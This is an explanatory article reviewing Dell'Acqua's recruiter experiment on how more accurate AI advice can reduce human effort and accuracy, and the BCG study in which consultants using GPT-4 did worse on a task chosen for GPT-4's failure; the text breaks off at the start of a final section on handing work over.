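# Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" study and the BCG "jagged frontier" experiment

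## Why more accurate AI advice could lead to worse decisions

"Falling asleep at the wheel" describes how people can stop checking the advice of an AI system that is usually right, and so let its remaining mistakes through. If the effect is strong enough, a more accurate AI could lead its user to make worse decisions than a less accurate one would. Raising AI accuracy, the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation alone is correct, therefore does not necessarily raise combined accuracy, the share in which the person's final decision is correct.

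Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a management researcher at Harvard Business School, has led two relevant experiments. In the first, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters to screen job applications and randomly varied the accuracy of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the more accurate of two imperfect AIs spent less time per application and, on one of two accuracy measures, did worse than those with the less accurate one. In the second, a year later, consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used OpenAI's GPT-4 did worse than unaided colleagues on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 gets it wrong.

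### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists had been studying misplaced reliance on machines for decades. They use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Half the students had only instruments, and half also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students with the computer that the instruments were always right but the computer could be wrong. These students still followed its false prompts about 65% of the time, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the computer failed to announce an event, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the computer.

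Those figures cover only the events on which the computer failed. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same design and error rates, in which aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events and unaided students averaged 83.68. So people can show clear automation bias and still do better with the aid than without it. The aided students relied on the computer too much even though they underestimated its accuracy: they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. The experiment had only one aid, so it could not show how these results change as the aid improves.

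People also err in the other direction, by rejecting a more accurate model. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, such as the success of past business-school applicants. Participants then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had seen it forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This generally held even among people who had seen it outperform the human. This algorithm aversion cost participants money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

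### When effort stops paying

Both of these are errors of judgment, but the argument Dell'Acqua built on holds even if workers make no such error, as long as they find effort tiresome.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who wants a good project chosen. The AI identifies the projects' values with probability E, and the worker identifies them with probability e, where e is the worker's effort. When the AI makes the final decision, the worker's findings matter only if the AI fails to identify the values, which happens with probability 1 − E. A better AI therefore reduces the return on effort, so the worker tries less hard. Economists call such inputs strategic substitutes. Letting the worker make the final decision weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, as long as the worker is reasonably content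 with what the AI would choose.

Even in their simplest case, a better AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose effort e costs the worker e²/2, a successful choice is worth 1 to the worker, and the worker and employer want the same project. If the AI succeeds with probability E, the worker sets e = 1 − E, and the employer's payoff is proportional to E + (1 − E)². This equals 1 with a useless AI, because the worker does everything, and 1 with a perfect AI, but only 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time. When the AI succeeds less than half the time, a slight improvement lowers the employer's payoff, so the employer would prefer a worse AI.

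Athey and colleagues also asked whether people working with a good AI might "fall asleep at the wheel", so the phrase predates the recruiter study. Miller (2020), explaining their paper for Stanford's business school, gave human resource managers as an example of people who might put in less effort. The paper is purely theoretical, and Dell'Acqua added a version of the theory about judging individual cases, then an experiment.

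### The model, step by step

A recruiter faces a candidate who is good with probability p and otherwise bad. The machine sends a signal s between 0 and 1, with density a·s^(a−1) if the candidate is good and a·(1−s)^(a−1) if the candidate is bad, where a is the machine's precision. At a = 1, both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As a grows, the signal concentrates near 1 for good candidates and near 0 for bad ones, and in the limit it reveals which type the candidate is.

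The recruiter then works out the posterior, meaning the probability that the candidate is good given the signal. By Bayes' rule it is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now decide from the posterior alone or examine the application properly. Using the posterior alone takes no effort and gives the right answer with probability P (if hiring) or 1 − P (if rejecting). Examining the application always gives the right answer but takes effort valued at C, a number between 0 and 1/2. A correct decision is worth 1, so examining is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore examines only when P lies between C and 1 − C, where real doubt remains after the machine's advice.

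Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the candidate is good by (s/(1−s))^(a−1), where s is the signal and a is its precision. The ratio s/(1−s) exceeds 1 when the signal is above 1/2, so a larger a raises the posterior. When the signal is below 1/2, a larger a lowers it. If s = 0.8 and the prior p = 1/2, then a = 2 gives odds of 4 to 1 and a posterior of 80%, while a = 2.74 gives odds of about 11 to 1 and a posterior near 92%. A recruiter with C = 0.1 examines the application whenever the posterior is between 10% and 90%. This recruiter reads the application and gets it right when a = 2, but hires without reading it when a = 2.74 and is wrong about one time in twelve.

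This is the trade-off behind the first theorem, which Dell'Acqua titles "More Precise AI Can Result In Poorer Decisions". In the proof, the recruiter is always right both when the machine is useless, because they examine everyone, and when it is perfect, even though they examine no one. Anywhere between, the recruiter follows some recommendations without examining the candidates, and a few of those recommendations are wrong, so combined accuracy plotted against a is U-shaped.

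In the written proof, the formula for combined accuracy uses P as the probability that a recruiter is right to reject a candidate, when it should use 1 − P. This error doesn't affect the argument, which relies on the end points. The proof also requires the prior p to lie between C and 1 − C, but doesn't state this condition. If p is below C, good candidates are so rare that a recruiter with a useless machine does better to reject everyone without examining them, and the left end of the U falls below perfect accuracy.

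### A worked example

The numbers below are this reference's own illustration, computed from the equations above with p = 1/2. An AI acting alone hires when s is above 1/2 and is wrong with probability (1/2)^a. It is therefore 75% accurate when a = 2 and 85% accurate when a ≈ 2.74, the two accuracy levels in the recruiter experiment. Let t be the signal at which the recruiter becomes sure enough to hire without reading the application. Then t satisfies (t/(1−t))^(a−1) = (1−C)/C, and the combined error is (1−t)^a.

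| Cost of effort (C) | AI accuracy | Examined, per 1,000 | Followed unread, per 1,000 | Mistakes, per 1,000 | Combined accuracy | Combined accuracy minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 800 | 200 | 10 | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 491 | 509 | 16 | 98.4% | 93.5% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 400 | 600 | 90 | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 199 | 801 | 71 | 92.9% | 86.9% |

The better AI leads to worse decisions when checking takes little effort. Its unchecked recommendations are less likely to be wrong (about 3% are, against 5%), but the recruiter accepts two and a half times as many without checking. When checking takes a lot of effort, the recruiter already follows the 75% AI on most candidates, so switching to the better AI reduces checking by less, and the more accurate advice improves decisions overall. The two AIs lead to equally good decisions when the effort of checking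 is set at about 0.205.

Decisions are least accurate with an AI that is about 85% accurate when the cost of effort, C, is 0.1, and with one that is about 75% accurate when C is 0.3. Upgrading from a 75% to an 85% AI therefore makes decisions worse in the first case and better in the second. The theorem shows only that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, and predicting the effect of a particular upgrade requires knowing C for the people involved. A little oddly, this upgrade hurts the decisions of the conscientious recruiter, who finds it easier to put in effort. The loss is modest, about six extra mistakes per thousand decisions.

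### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The boldest assumption is that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. It implies that a recruiter with no AI makes no mistakes, so any imperfect AI lowers accuracy compared with none. In the experiment, however, recruiters were more accurate on average with AI than without it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification and remarks that if effort improved accuracy without perfecting it, the tension would remain and the curve would be J-shaped, with its left end lower than its right.

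That remark is correct, but the dip in the J can be very shallow. If the recruiter in the illustration is right 90% of the time after a careful look and follows that judgment, then with C = 0.1, combined accuracy starts at 90% with a useless AI, falls to about 89.5% with an AI that is right roughly 68% of the time, and returns to 90.0% with the 75% AI. It reaches 92.7% with the 85% AI, so the upgrade that lowered accuracy in the table now raises it. For the upgrade to lower accuracy at the same C, a careful look would have to be right about 98% of the time, which is a high bar for résumé screening.

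A simpler model produces the same reversal without assuming that humans make no mistakes. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) consider a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. The person accepts whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus a discount. The discount is the cost of effort divided by the stakes (the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one). Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the discount is 0.1. If the AI is 75% likely to be right on every case, the person does the work and scores 90%. If it is 85% likely to be right on every case, the person accepts its answers and scores 85%. The person is then overrelying on the AI, since their own judgment would have been more accurate, even though they are fully informed and perfectly rational.

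The two calculations assume the same person and the same cost, but they disagree because only Dell'Acqua's model lets the recruiter see which cases are doubtful. The strength of the signal identifies those cases, and the recruiter puts effort into them. In the simpler example every case looks alike, so the person stops making an effort on all of them at once. How much effort people make therefore depends largely on whether they can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports the same lesson from work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

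The last column of the table subtracts the recruiter's effort from accuracy, and by that measure the recruiter gains from the better AI in both cases. In general, a rational recruiter who weighs accuracy against their own effort is never worse off with a more informative signal. The loss from less accurate decisions falls on an employer who cares about accuracy but doesn't bear that effort. The employer could pay for more care, and Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives may help. But Bastani and Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rare, so an employer may rationally prefer a less reliable AI.

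Employers may also care about how much work gets done. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who can use the effort saved on one project to take on another. In their model, a more capable AI always raises total output if the worker judges its ability correctly, but can lower output if the worker overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort. This is compatible with the U-shape because Qi and Wang count successful projects, while Dell'Acqua counts correct decisions on a fixed set of cases. "Worse" in the first theorem therefore means less accurate per case, without counting the value of the time saved.

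Dell'Acqua's second theorem is about the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and states that it makes combined decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underestimates the AI's precision will be unsure in cases where a well-informed colleague would not, and so will examine more applications and get those right. The proof again requires a prior between C and 1 − C. Above all, it requires that effort always lead to the right answer, because otherwise examining more applications could make decisions worse. Dell'Acqua notes that this assumption rules out an AI that is more accurate than the person. But Dietvorst and colleagues first documented algorithm aversion in cases where the algorithm was more accurate than people, and there it made forecasts worse. In Qi and Wang's model, too, underrating the AI slows the gains from improving it.

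The model also assumes that the recruiter weighs the signal exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which real people may not do. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, shows that a more capable AI can lower accuracy for a reason other than laziness. If the AI draws on the same evidence as the worker and the worker treats its advice as independent confirmation, the worker counts that evidence twice. Distrusting the AI can then help by offsetting the double counting. In ChatBench, a dataset of people working with chatbots, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points even though workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Bennouna estimates that correcting their trust would still have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, but almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

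Double counting and slacking could produce the same drop in combined accuracy, so telling them apart requires a measure of effort. In the recruiter experiment, Dell'Acqua recorded how many seconds and clicks each recruiter spent on every application.

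## The recruiter experiment and what its tables show

### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua found his 181 recruiters on an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience in human resources. He gave each recruiter 44 applications for a software engineering job. They saw one application at a time and decided whether to call the candidate for an interview. They could pick any number of candidates but had to judge them on mathematical ability alone. A recruitment agency helped word the task so that it would look like ordinary paid work.

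In real hiring, nobody finds out whether the rejected candidates would have been any good. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), which includes a maths test, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths. A decision counted as correct if the recruiter interviewed someone who scored above a set threshold or turned down someone who scored below it.

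He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of 45 or 46. The control group had no AI, one group had the 75% AI, and one had the 85% AI. The fourth had "perfect prediction", which was the right answer for each candidate, presented as advice from an AI tool that was right more than 99% of the time. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was.

The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write algorithms that predict people's maths scores from biographical details. The 85% AI was the most accurate of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. Their mistakes were therefore the kind that real software makes, rather than right answers that an experimenter had flipped at random. The engineers also worked longer when they had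 better training data, because an extra hour of work then achieved more. This suggests that the effect of better inputs on effort depends on whether they replace it or make it more productive.

Each recruiter began with four practice applications without AI, then did eight more with whatever AI their group had. After each one, they learned whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted toward the results, and recruiters got no feedback on them. Dell'Acqua paid them for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25, plus up to $20 for accuracy. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 people and 5,184 decisions. The most important comparison, between the 85% AI and the 75% AI, includes only 81 people.

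### Accuracy

In the table below, each figure for a group with AI is the control group's average plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that AI's effect. The follow rates are his estimates with nothing added.

| Group | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score on 10-point scale | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
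| 85% AI | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect prediction | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

AI advice raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average, mostly because of the perfect-prediction AI, which raised it by 12.5 points. The 75% AI raised it by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 2.1.

The gap between the two imperfect AIs is therefore one point, which could easily be chance. The p-value is about 0.5, meaning that if the two AIs had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. The p-value implies a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true gap could be as much as four points in favour of the 75% AI or two points in favour of the 85% AI. The difference between the two AIs is not statistically significant, even though the 75% AI's advantage over no AI is significant and the 85% AI's is not.

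Dell'Acqua's other measure takes confidence into account. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5, and he combined that rating with whether the decision was correct to get a score from 1 to 10. A correct decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, a wrong one made with extreme confidence scores 1, and hesitant decisions fall in the middle. On this scale the 75% AI group scored 0.21 points higher than the 85% AI group (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after he also adjusts for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications). This difference is the evidence for the headline finding that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate.

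Dell'Acqua writes that he preregistered both measures, recording them before he contacted any recruiter. But two measures give a study two chances of a positive result, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.025.

Most of the 0.21-point gap also seems to come from confidence rather than better decisions. Turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most nine points to its score, so one extra correct decision per hundred adds at most 0.09 to the average. The rest of the gap must come from recruiters with the 75% AI being surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong. That could help an employer who takes a second look at doubtful cases.

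### Time and clicks

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds, or 50%, longer on each application than the control group, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less than the control group, which is well within the margin of error. Dell'Acqua writes that the 75% AI group also clicked more than the 85% AI group, but that difference isn't significant (p = 0.29, or 0.49 with the extra adjustments). The 75% AI group opened about as many sections of each application as the 85% AI group but spent longer on them.

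Compared with having no AI, the weaker (75%) AI made recruiters spend longer looking, but the stronger AI did not measurably reduce that time. The title "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" suggests that good AI made attentive people careless, which these results don't show.

This doesn't fit the formal model very well, because the model implies that the control group should have put in the most effort. The perfect-prediction group doesn't fit well either. These recruiters had an AI that was always right and eight practice cases where they could see that, yet they spent as long on each application as the 85% AI group did. They also overruled the AI 15% of the time, and were wrong every time.

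One possible explanation is that 20 seconds is already a quick look. At that pace, all 44 applications take about 15 minutes of the paid hour, so a good AI may not have been able to save much effort. The 75% AI may have added so much time because it was wrong in a quarter of cases, and recruiters felt obliged to weigh its opinion against their own, which takes longer than forming just one opinion.

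The wording of the instructions may also have influenced the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a sceptical blog post about the study, notes that the instructions gave the two AIs different descriptions as well as different percentages. They said the 85% AI had been performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it had selected. The 75% AI had been performing "well" with "some" mistakes, and the company was "pleased" with its candidates. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect but that the words may have. He would like the experiment rerun with different combinations of words and numbers.

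The practice cases don't rule this out. In eight cases, the 85% AI makes about one mistake on average and the 75% AI makes two, so recruiters could hardly have noticed the difference themselves. Their beliefs about their AI must have come largely from the description. If the description was responsible, then, as Collins points out, an employer could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without making it worse.

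### Learning, experience and following the AI

In the abstract, Dell'Acqua adds that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. But their advantage over the control group was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16. On the 10-point scale, the advantage was about 0.3 points both times. The control group, which had no AI to learn to work with, also improved, from 70.9% to 73.8%. In the body of the paper, Dell'Acqua calls the differences between the two halves minimal.

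The 75% AI group may have learned something during the practice cases, but Dell'Acqua reports no results for those. The extra time they spent seemed to shrink, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half to 7.8 in the second. He doesn't test whether this drop could be due to chance. If it is real, the extra attention might not last through weeks of ordinary work.

He also writes that more experienced recruiters drove the effects. Recruiters counted as experienced if they agreed, in a survey after the task, that they had considerable experience in recruiting. Of the recruiters, 113 were experienced and 49 were not, which leaves about a dozen less experienced recruiters per group. On the 10-point scale, the 75% AI raised scores by 0.29 among experienced recruiters and by 0.12 among the others. Dell'Acqua reports no test of whether these effects differ. A rough test based on his standard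 errors gives a difference of 0.18 with a standard error of about 0.30, which is far from statistically significant.

With the 85% AI, the effects on that scale are 0.06 for experienced recruiters and 0.07 for the others, so it's hard to see why Dell'Acqua writes that experience led to worse performance with this AI. The experiment is too small to show that experts are more willing to think for themselves, though that is plausible.

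Dell'Acqua then tries to show that following the AI is what lowered accuracy. Recruiters who follow advice more often may differ in other ways from those who follow it less, so he uses a technique called instrumental variables instead of comparing them directly. Random assignment to the 85% AI instead of the 75% AI raised the follow rate by 21 percentage points. With this technique, the whole difference in accuracy between the groups is attributed to this extra following, so the estimate is essentially the gap in accuracy divided by the gap in follow rates. On the 10-point scale that is −0.21 divided by 0.21, or about −1, close to the −1.08 he reports. This is the same borderline result in different units. For yes-or-no accuracy, the estimate is again indistinguishable from zero.

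The technique also assumes that assignment affects accuracy only by changing how often recruiters follow the AI. That is doubtful, because following an AI that is right 85% of the time has different consequences from following one that is right 75% of the time. The group with the 75% AI also spent longer reading, so they may have been better at choosing which recommendations to reject, regardless of how many they rejected.

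### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins mainly objects that the employer would have done better without the recruiters. Letting them make the final decision lowered accuracy from 85% to about 74% with the 85% AI and added almost nothing with the 75% AI. He concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, employers should remove the people instead of trying to keep them attentive.

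Some arithmetic shows where the lost 11 points went. The calculation below does not appear in the paper and uses rounded averages, so its results are approximate. Let F be the follow rate, a the AI's accuracy, and y the share of all cases in which recruiters reject a wrong recommendation. The AI is wrong in 1 − a of cases, so recruiters follow wrong advice in 1 − a − y of cases and right advice in F − (1 − a − y). They are correct when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so

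combined accuracy = F − 1 + a + 2y

With perfect prediction, a = 1 and y = 0, so combined accuracy should equal the follow rate. The reported figures are 84.8% and 84.9%, which suggests that the formula matches how Dell'Acqua measured following. Solving for y with the two imperfect AIs gives these results:

| Per 100 applications | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
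|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% AI | 67 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| 75% AI | 52 | 23 | 24 | 1 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI caught about half of its errors but overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Since most of its recommendations were correct, they lost 18 right answers and gained 8 for every 100 recommendations. Catching every remaining error would have gained them only 7 more. Their bigger problem was therefore relying on the AI too little, although people cite the study as evidence of overreliance.

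Dell'Acqua writes that the tension between good AI and human effort matters most where workers have private information that machines lack or can't use as well. In such work, letting the AI decide alone would waste what people know. The recruiters did know something, since they rejected wrong recommendations more than twice as often as right ones. But the experiment gave them little private information. The algorithms predicted maths ability from biographical details, and the recruiters had to rely on much the same kind of details, plus their own experience. A task in which recruiters also spoke to the candidates would have tested his idea better.

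Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations develop "custom AI" that keeps people engaged where their attention improves the result, rather than simply using worse AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article looking back at the study, gives examples such as marking borderline cases as uncertain or prompting people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. The recruiter experiment didn't test any of these designs.

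The results for the 75% AI are harder to accept. They imply that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, even though recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters and the AI would each have been wrong about a quarter of the time, but almost never about the same candidate. One would expect their errors to overlap often, because the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls, which are hard for people too. Recruiters who ignored the AI would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their errors were unrelated to its errors, but the reported follow rate is only 53%.

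Rounding can't explain this. The implied share of errors caught would fall to 75% only if the AI had been right just 55% or so of the time on the scored applications. The paper offers no explanation. Dell'Acqua may have recorded or estimated the follow rate for this group incorrectly, but checking that would require the data. The instrumental-variable estimate depends on the same follow rate, which is another reason not to rely on that estimate.

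### Publication and replication

Dell'Acqua's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), has a chapter on keeping people engaged when they work with AI, which is evidently this study. The study still seems to be a working paper four years later. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2026 journal article on the BCG experiment, and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, another 2026 article about an experiment with AI at work, both cite it as a 2022 working paper.

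The preregistration (qp8et on the Open Science Framework) was under embargo when the paper came out, and Collins still couldn't read it in December 2024. It could show whether Dell'Acqua had planned to use the 10-point scale as the main measure, and whether he had planned the comparison by experience.

There also appears to be no direct replication. Collins guesses that the accuracy gap would not replicate, because the difference between the treatments was slight and the p-value was close to 0.05. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, which seems reasonable given the tables.

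The closest later test is *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), in which online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with varying amounts of information from an AI. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua would expect, but the benefit of more precise advice outweighed the loss. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with his, but their participants were not professionals, and they varied how much of one AI's assessment people saw, while he varied which AI people had. The best arrangement they found let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's assessment.

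## The BCG task that GPT-4 got wrong

On average, the recruiters were more accurate with AI advice than without it. At BCG, Dell'Acqua and eight co-authors found a task on which AI made professionals less accurate. Their experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's consultants below managerial rank, and used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. They released the results in September 2023 and published them in *Organization Science* in March 2026 as "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier".

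The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. People can't tell which side a task falls on from how hard it seems. On 18 product-development tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, went about 25% faster and got quality grades roughly 30% higher than consultants without it.

### How the task worked

The other 373 consultants worked on a case outside the frontier. The researchers adapted it from the business cases BCG uses in job interviews. The case was about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Each consultant had to write a note of 500 to 750 words telling the chief executive which brand to invest in for revenue growth, and how to improve that brand.

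The consultants had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant and pointed to a different brand. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The researchers tried several versions of the task before settling on this one. The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* says it was difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI.

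Every consultant first did a similar case without AI, about the company's sales channels. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an "overview", a set of videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Consultants had up to an hour and could submit early. Those who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost that recognition, and BCG commended the top 20% to their supervisors.

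### Correct answers

| Group | Consultants | Chose the correct brand | Average time | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 plus overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the control group. That is a relative drop of about 23%. They were wrong more than twice as often, about 35% of the time compared with 15%. The abstract of the journal article mistakenly gives the drop as "19%", although the 2023 abstract correctly gave it as "19 percentage points".

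The overall fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4 without the overview, where the fall was 14 points with a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers report a p-value of 0.002 for this comparison, but their percentages and group sizes imply about 0.01. That is still decent evidence of harm, but it would probably not pass the correction for multiple comparisons, which the researchers say all their main results pass.

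The overview of how to prompt didn't help. Consultants who got it were right about 11 percentage points less often than those with GPT-4 alone, though that gap could be chance (p = 0.08). Experience at the firm seems to have mattered. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to be right than longer-serving colleagues with similar results on the first case. That figure combines all three groups, with and without AI, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 misled newcomers more.

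Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the correct brand. Some may have overruled its answer, and others may have got a better one by asking better questions. The article gives no success rate for GPT-4 working alone, so it's hard to tell how often each happened.

### Time and presentation

Consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the case than the control group, and those who also had the overview spent 30% less. Adjusted for how long each person took on the first case, the reductions are about 12% and 30%. Even the control group left more than 20 minutes of the hour unused on average, so time pressure doesn't explain the difference.

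Some of the saved time probably came from faster drafting rather than lost attention, since GPT-4 can write a 600-word note in well under a minute. Consultants with GPT-4 saved a similar share of time on the tasks inside the frontier, where they reached the last question 22% to 28% sooner and did better work. It would be more useful to know whether the GPT-4 users who chose the wrong brand spent less time than those who chose the right one, or how long each spent on the interview notes.

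BCG consultants and business students who did not know which brand was correct also graded how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They scored recommendations written with GPT-4 about 1.0 points higher than the control group's, or 1.5 points higher if the writer had also received the overview.

GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as correct ones. Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages suggests that a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while a correct one written without it scored about 6. These figures are rough because only 105 people in the whole arm were wrong. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong one. The 2023 version called this measure "recommendation quality". The journal article calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is a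 better name because the score ignores whether the recommendation is correct.

### Comparing the two experiments

| | Recruiter experiment | BCG outside-the-frontier task |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 short yes-or-no decisions per person | One written case per person |
| AI | Fixed recommendations | GPT-4, with which people could converse |
| What people knew about its errors | Its overall error rate | Not where it would fail |
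| Cases the imperfect AI got wrong | 15% or 25% | The only case, chosen for that reason |
| Comparison groups | No AI, two imperfect AIs, perfect prediction | No AI, GPT-4, GPT-4 plus overview |
| Time, compared with no AI | Longer with the 75% AI, about the same with the 85% AI | 18% or 30% less |
| Accuracy, compared with no AI | Higher on average | 19 points lower on average |

Dell'Acqua's earlier work anticipated the general pattern that skilled people who are paid to be accurate may put in less time and accept a capable system's mistakes. His theory fit this pattern better than his data did, since only the BCG consultants spent measurably less time than colleagues working without AI.

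The recruiter results gave no indication of net harm. Dell'Acqua's formal model predicted it, but only because it assumed that people who make an effort are never wrong.

Much of the contrast comes from which cases the researchers counted. The recruiters' accuracy is an average over applications the AI got right and ones it got wrong, while the BCG case is one the AI gets wrong. The recruiters' follow rates imply that they caught only about half of the 85%-accurate AI's errors, whereas recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time overall. If Dell'Acqua had scored only the applications this AI got wrong, he might have found net harm too, though those applications may also have been harder for people working alone.

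In the BCG experiment, by contrast, a mix of cases could have shown a net benefit. As a rough illustration, suppose unaided consultants are right 84.5% of the time on every case, and GPT-4 lowers their accuracy by 19 points when it is wrong. If it raises their accuracy by 5 points when it is right, it helps overall as long as it is wrong on fewer than about one case in five. If it adds the maximum possible 15.5 points, it could be wrong on up to about 45% of cases and still help overall. The experiment can't show which situation is closer to real consulting, because it had only one task outside the frontier, chosen because GPT-4 failed on it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that their preregistration contained neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks.

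What people knew about the AI may matter as much as its accuracy. The recruiters knew their AI's error rate, but the consultants had no comparable information about GPT-4. It writes fluently whether or not it is right, and the consultants used it on only one case, without finding out whether its answer was correct. Some may have trusted it because they misjudged what it could do, rather than because they had decided checking wasn't worth the effort.

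The BCG experiment also had no group with a weaker AI, so although it shows that access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on this case, it can't show that GPT-4's high quality made people less careful. Consultants might have caught the same mistake from a weaker model, or accepted it just as often. The group with the overview doesn't settle this, because it also used GPT-4.

### How much of GPT-4's text consultants kept

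The appendix to the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* has a measure called "retainment", which looks at first like direct evidence of careless copying. For each answer, the researchers found the most similar response that GPT-4 had given that person. They counted the smallest number of character edits, d, needed to turn one text into the other, and calculated

retainment = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

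A score of 1 means the consultant submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, and a score near 0 means they kept almost none of it. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could get by changing a few words. Consultants who had received the overview tended to keep more of GPT-4's text.

But these figures cover only the product-development tasks inside the frontier, where consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text got better grades. Keeping all of it rather than none corresponded to a gain of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers also warn that consultants who kept most of the text may still have used their judgment, since they may have refined it over several prompts before copying it.

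In the discussion section of the same version, the researchers nevertheless write that people whose performance suffered tended to adopt the output blindly, and they cite the retainment score. They did not calculate that score for the Kleding case, so it can't support a claim about that case. They left the measure out of the journal article.

### Handing the work over

Members of the same team later wrote two working papers based on how consultants used GPT-4 on the Kleding case. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral candidate at the University of Warwick, led both, and Dell'Acqua is a co-author of each.

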